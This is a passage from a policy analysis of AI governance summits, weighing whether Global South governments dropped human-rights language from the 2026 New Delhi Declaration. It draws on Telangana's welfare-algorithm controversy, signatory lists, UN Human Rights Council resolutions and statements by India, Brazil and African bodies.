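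In July the Internet Freedom Foundation and ASEEM asked Reddy to halt the plan. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) lists their demands, which include a public audit of Samagra Vedika, the return of benefits to people who wrongly lost them, and human review before the state denies anyone a benefit. They also asked the state to carry out the field checks the Supreme Court had ordered four years earlier.

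### Would rights wording in a summit statement make any difference?

A sceptic could say that stronger wording in a non-binding statement would not have restored Bee's rice. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, unintentionally supplied evidence for this view in its response to the Paris summit. Its *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) called the summit statement's language on human rights "weak and generic" and criticised the summit for concentrating on private companies' AI and neglecting public bodies' use of AI in welfare, migration and policing.

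Telangana also gives the sceptic some support. India signed the Paris statement in February 2025, and 15 months later one of its largest welfare systems was moving towards less human involvement. This is a weak test, because Telangana's government is run by a rival of the national ruling party and did not sign the statement itself. Still, it is hard to name anyone the phrase "human rights based" has helped.

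But the promises of access are just as non-binding, and their supporters don't think they're pointless. A voluntary promise is more useful when someone attaches a task or a budget to it. The Paris signatories did this for access, with a new platform and incubator, but not for human rights. ARTICLE 19 therefore wanted stronger wording. For example, governments could have agreed to tell people before an automated system stops their benefits and to offer them a human review. That would still have been voluntary, but campaigners in Telangana could have quoted it to the chief minister. The Paris wording was not that specific, so its removal in New Delhi probably had very little direct effect on families like Bee's. It may matter more to negotiators at later summits, who will have no recent wording on human rights to build on.

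### What the New Delhi initiatives had delivered

The declaration did include several voluntary initiatives to carry out its promises of access. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations behind it, while *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian think tank CPPR, gives the number as 22 countries. The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of successful AI projects that other countries can copy. The Trusted AI Commons is meant to be a shared library of tools for testing and auditing AI systems and reducing bias.

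The initiatives' founding texts may contain human rights wording even though the declaration does not. The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to addressing the critics' concerns, since a state could use its tools to check welfare software for unfair errors. But according to CPPR, its framework requires no compliance and creates no liability. India hosts a small secretariat for the project, which 22 countries and UNICEF, but not the United States, had endorsed by February 2026. A related initiative, the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, aims to widen access to services across languages, abilities and genders, and 20 countries and UNICEF have backed it. Some governments were evidently willing to go further on inclusion in a smaller group than in the main declaration.

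There is little public evidence of results. The Impact Commons was online by April 2026, with entries in a standard format covering outcomes, partners and required resources. One describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms and now being tested in Africa. A call for tools for the Trusted AI Commons ran until the end of March. By late 2026 no published account appeared to show a country gaining computing power through the Charter, or a government fixing a public system with tools from the Trusted AI Commons. Such projects often take longer than nine months, but outsiders will struggle to judge them even later because, as Hickok and colleagues pointed out, the summits have no system for tracking whether governments keep their promises.

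Singh and colleagues think the Impact Commons needs stable funding and constant upkeep to stay reliable. They also suggest adding "failure stories" about projects that missed their goals or harmed users. Samagra Vedika would be a good candidate. A government that looked only at the money saved and the cards cancelled could easily mistake it for a success, as India's did in its Economic Survey in 2019.

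## Do Global South governments see human rights framing as a Western agenda?

Human rights may be missing from the New Delhi text because no government insisted on them. The broader explanation, that the Global South sees human rights language as a Western agenda, can mean that governments reject human rights as foreign. It can also mean that they accept human rights but care more about economic rights, sovereignty and the right to development (the right to take part in and benefit from a country's development). Or they may distrust the Western states that invoke human rights, whatever they think of the rights themselves. Only outright rejection would make it hard for a government to sign a text like the Paris statement.

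### The older debate

Hansa Mehta, who represented India on the drafting commission, helped to write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948). The UN's own history credits her with changing "All men are born free and equal" in an early draft to "All human beings are born free and equal". But most of Africa and parts of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote on the declaration, so their later governments could fairly say that their countries had not been consulted.

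In the 1993 Bangkok Declaration, Asian governments, including those of India and China, accepted that human rights are "universal in nature" but wanted states to bear in mind "national and regional particularities". They reaffirmed the right to development, which the UN General Assembly had declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against. They also objected to using human rights as an instrument of political pressure or a condition for aid. The signatories were arguing about priorities and Western conduct, though critics often cite the declaration as Asia's rejection of human rights. More than 100 Asian and Pacific campaign groups also met in Bangkok and said that defending human rights does not encroach on national sovereignty.

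Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-born legal scholar, made the best-known academic case for this distrust in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001). He argued that human rights campaigns repeatedly portray a savage non-Western state harming helpless victims, whom Western institutions come to save. He wanted the movement to abandon this story so that people outside the West could shape human rights as equals. A government that agreed with Mutua could support a right to appeal against an algorithm's decision and still resent being lectured about that right by the country that sold it the software.

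### Comparing the signatories

Fifty-one countries are on both the Paris list published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office and the latest New Delhi list from India's Ministry of External Affairs. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Rwanda and Senegal. South Africa, Nigeria, Djibouti, Thailand, Uruguay and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. The three countries that joined after the official list of 89 were all Latin American, so they do not change this.

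| Region | Countries that signed in Paris | Countries that endorsed in New Delhi | Countries on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| South Asia | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Support grew in all three regions after human rights were removed from the text, but the host had also changed, so the wording may not be what had kept governments away. Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Maldives had good reasons to join a declaration promoted by their largest neighbour, whatever it said. The reasons for not endorsing it are just as hard to determine. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so more than two dozen did not endorse the declaration. South Africa and Nigeria are not on the list and do not appear to have explained why.

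Signatures reveal little about governments' views on human rights wording, because no government had to choose between the two texts. In 2025 Kenya could sign the Paris statement or sign nothing, and a year later it had the same choice about the New Delhi Declaration. It accepted both, which it could have done whether it liked human rights wording, disliked it or didn't much care. A vote on whether to include the phrase would have been far more informative, but neither summit held one.

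The lists of signatories can be misleading, as Bangladesh shows. It did not sign in Paris, and the Indian news agency IANS reported that it joined the New Delhi Declaration in the days after the summit. That autumn it led the UN Human Rights Council's first resolution devoted to AI, although the two lists alone would probably place it among the governments that prefer a text without human rights.

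### The Human Rights Council's AI resolution

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution at a session that ended on 7 October 2026. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an assessment for the International Commission of Jurists, credits Bangladesh and other Global South states with leading it. The Council warned of the threats AI systems pose, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026). About a week earlier, Bangladesh's ambassador to the UN, Irene Khan, called for human rights, equality and non-discrimination in AI development. The Bangladesh Today's *Human rights, equality must be ensured in AI development* (2026) reported that she also wanted countries to use the technology for sustainable development.

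The resolution's content reflects its sponsors' priorities. Velez highlighted its demand that technical capacity should not be concentrated among a few actors. A joint assessment by campaign groups, ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), welcomed the resolution's attention to economic, social and cultural rights, and its recognition that countries have adopted AI unevenly while a few places collect most of the wealth. But the groups regretted that it did not sufficiently address AI surveillance or the freedoms of assembly and association. A human rights text would constrain the governments negotiating it most on these subjects.

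The Bangladeshi initiative had precedents. Brazil, Morocco and Singapore were among the six states behind a 2023 UN Human Rights Council resolution on digital technologies, and the group chose to focus on AI, according to the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2023). In 2024 the Gambian ambassador in Geneva was one of three signatories of The Gambia, Luxembourg and the Republic of Korea's *Human Rights* (2024), a discussion paper on how the Council could promote a human rights-based approach to AI and keep the digital divide from deepening. The Council adopted the next resolution in the series, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote.

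A number of developing countries use human rights language about AI when they draft resolutions themselves, and they use it to raise economic rights and complain about concentrated power. This is good evidence that they don't reject human rights framing outright, but weaker evidence about the Global South as a whole, since the states that volunteer to lead such resolutions are presumably the ones that care most.

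Other states at the Council were more resistant, though not on AI in particular. Velez criticised Russia, China, Eritrea and Cuba for offering technical cooperation in place of scrutiny of abuses. But at the same session The Gambia, Mauritius, Malawi and South Africa supported a resolution on the atrocities in Sudan, so these governments were evidently willing to back scrutiny of another African state.

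### What India said at the UN

India's statements in 2026 are consistent with a government that accepts human rights but gives more weight to sovereignty and development. According to ANI, Kirti Vardhan Singh told the UN Global Dialogue in July that AI governance must uphold human rights, preserve human oversight and prevent misuse, and that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. Some speeches and sessions may have reflected them, but the New Delhi Declaration mentions none of the three.

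Singh added that the Global South could not take part meaningfully until the world closed the "glaring capacity gaps". He called the UN the right place to build consensus. That put India at odds with Washington, whose delegate in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI altogether.

In September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, also spoke of rights, but this time those of nations. He told the General Assembly that India believed in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system", with its own models and goals, according to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). He warned that misuse of AI was worsening bias. A few days earlier he had chaired a meeting of like-minded Global South countries and told them that AI must not create new divides, as Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026)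 reported.

A nation's right to shape its own AI could protect its citizens from a foreign company that ignores their language or takes their data, but not from their own government. Telangana exercised a very similar right when it built its welfare software, and Bismillah Bee still lost her rice. Asserting this right does not, however, amount to calling human rights Western. Jaishankar's complaint was about who controls the technology, and Singh had explicitly endorsed human rights only two months before.

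### Brazil's position

Brazil shares most of India's grievances but draws different conclusions from them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the New Delhi summit that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating Brazilians' data without giving enough back. When few control the algorithms, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) describes a government that had come to argue for digital sovereignty and rules made through the UN. The year before, as chair of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Brazil had secured a leaders' statement asking the UN to lead on global AI rules.

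The New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. Dias relays a report that Lula was reluctant to sign it, though he eventually did. If the report is right, Brazil is another country whose signature reveals little about its preferences. The disappointments Dias describes concern the UN and the power of technology companies, so they don't show that Lula hesitated because of the missing human rights wording.

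Brazil's interest in human rights is clearer at home. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that would let people demand an explanation of a high-risk system's decision, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. These are close to the protections that Bee needed. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, contrasts Brazil's demand for rights-based regulation with India's treatment of large technology companies as "essential infrastructure". The contrast has limits, because Lula also met Google's chief executive in New Delhi and talked about attracting data centres. Still, Brazil shows that a government can want enforceable individual rights for the same reason that it worries about American corporate power.

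### African texts

African institutions have combined development and human rights for decades. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments adopted in 1981, includes a right to development alongside individual rights such as a fair hearing. The UN adopted its declaration on the right to development five years later.

In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, called on states to make their use of AI compatible with the Charter and to ensure that imported AI suits African needs. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in 2024, is mostly about development but includes human rights and dignity among its guiding principles. The Paris signatories cited the strategy in their statement.

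The Commission consists of independent experts, so its resolution is weaker evidence of governments' views than the strategy is. The strategy, however, does not bind anyone to act on its principles. Still, both texts make it hard to describe the human rights framing of AI as something Europeans brought to Africa. The African Union Commission's signature in Paris was consistent with what African ministers had already approved.

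### Who calls it a Western agenda?

The clearest claim that human rights language is Western comes from one of its supporters, Anda Bologa. In a CEPA commentary on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology from September 2024, she called the inclusion of human rights law "a victory for the Western approach" over Russian and Chinese ideas of internet sovereignty. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact, and Bologa took Argentina's decision as a sign of "wide unease in the Global South".

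Argentina does not represent the Global South well. President Javier Milei had attacked the UN's development agenda as socialist that same week, which is nearly the opposite of what most developing countries say about it. The Compact that other developing countries accepted covers economic, social and cultural rights and the right to development as well as civil and political rights, so its wording is hard to call a purely Western victory.

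Russia tried to add a clause against interference in states' domestic affairs to the wider agreement containing the Compact. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. Many governments in the majority probably wanted to protect the agreement's development promises, so the vote was not a direct test of their support for human rights, but very few governments used it to side with Russia on sovereignty.

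The 2025 negotiations on the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue are a closer test. That June the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, said it could not support the current draft. GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that the bloc wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies, and a state-led process that left little room for companies or campaign groups. It does not report any objection from the bloc to human rights wording, which had become stronger in parts of the draft. GPD was campaigning for such wording, so it would have had good reason to report an objection. In August the General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus.

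The bloc's insistence on state control still matters for human rights, because campaign groups are often the ones who bring abuses to a forum's attention. A government can accept the phrase "human rights" while excluding these groups, who are the most likely to invoke it.

The list of governments that signed the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) is better evidence for the Western agenda view. The statement, from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promotes human rights online, condemns the use of AI to suppress dissent and calls for effective remedies. Most of the 24 signatories were European. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico signed, but no African or South Asian state did. Kenya and Ghana belonged to the coalition and did not sign, but neither did Japan and Australia, which were also members, so a missing signature is not necessarily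 a protest. The statement concentrates on surveillance, expression and privacy, which campaign groups found that the Bangladeshi resolution neglected. Governments may disagree more about which rights to put first than about whether human rights apply to AI.

Many organisations in the Global South want their own governments to use more human rights language. According to Mishra, India's Internet Freedom Foundation found that the New Delhi summit's talk of "democratisation" had not led to more discussion of rights, privacy and equality. These groups don't speak for governments, but their demands would make it harder for a minister to call human rights a foreign concern.

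Resentment of the West is easier to find in the November 2026 vote in which a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Aleshin (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti, quotes a Russian envoy as saying that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free of diktat from certain countries and corporations. But EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the dispute as being about procedure and the UN's role. Among developing countries, Mexico voted in favour with reservations, Paraguay voted against, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

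### Human rights in Geneva, 2026 and 2027

The first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva. ANI lists human rights among its subjects, along with AI's social and economic effects, the gaps between countries, and safe and trustworthy systems. Developing countries had wanted states to lead this forum, and it put human rights on its agenda, which the New Delhi working groups had not done. In September, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president said they had called for human-centred, inclusive governance that was attentive to developing countries, and that more delegations had spoken about AI than about human rights.

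At the Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He said that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that he also wanted a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. This demand is in tension with the G77's preference for states.

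Rösti announced that Switzerland would host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé reported three priorities for the summit: participation by everyone, including developing countries; closer links between rule-making, science and practical use; and governance that works in practice. Human rights were not among them. In August the Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction, chose Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry it out, and planned to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

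Switzerland endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February without any mention of human rights, but by July it was calling for AI to be anchored in them. India did almost exactly the same. India's silence in New Delhi is therefore weak evidence that the Global South finds human rights language too Western, because Switzerland, a Western country, was silent too.
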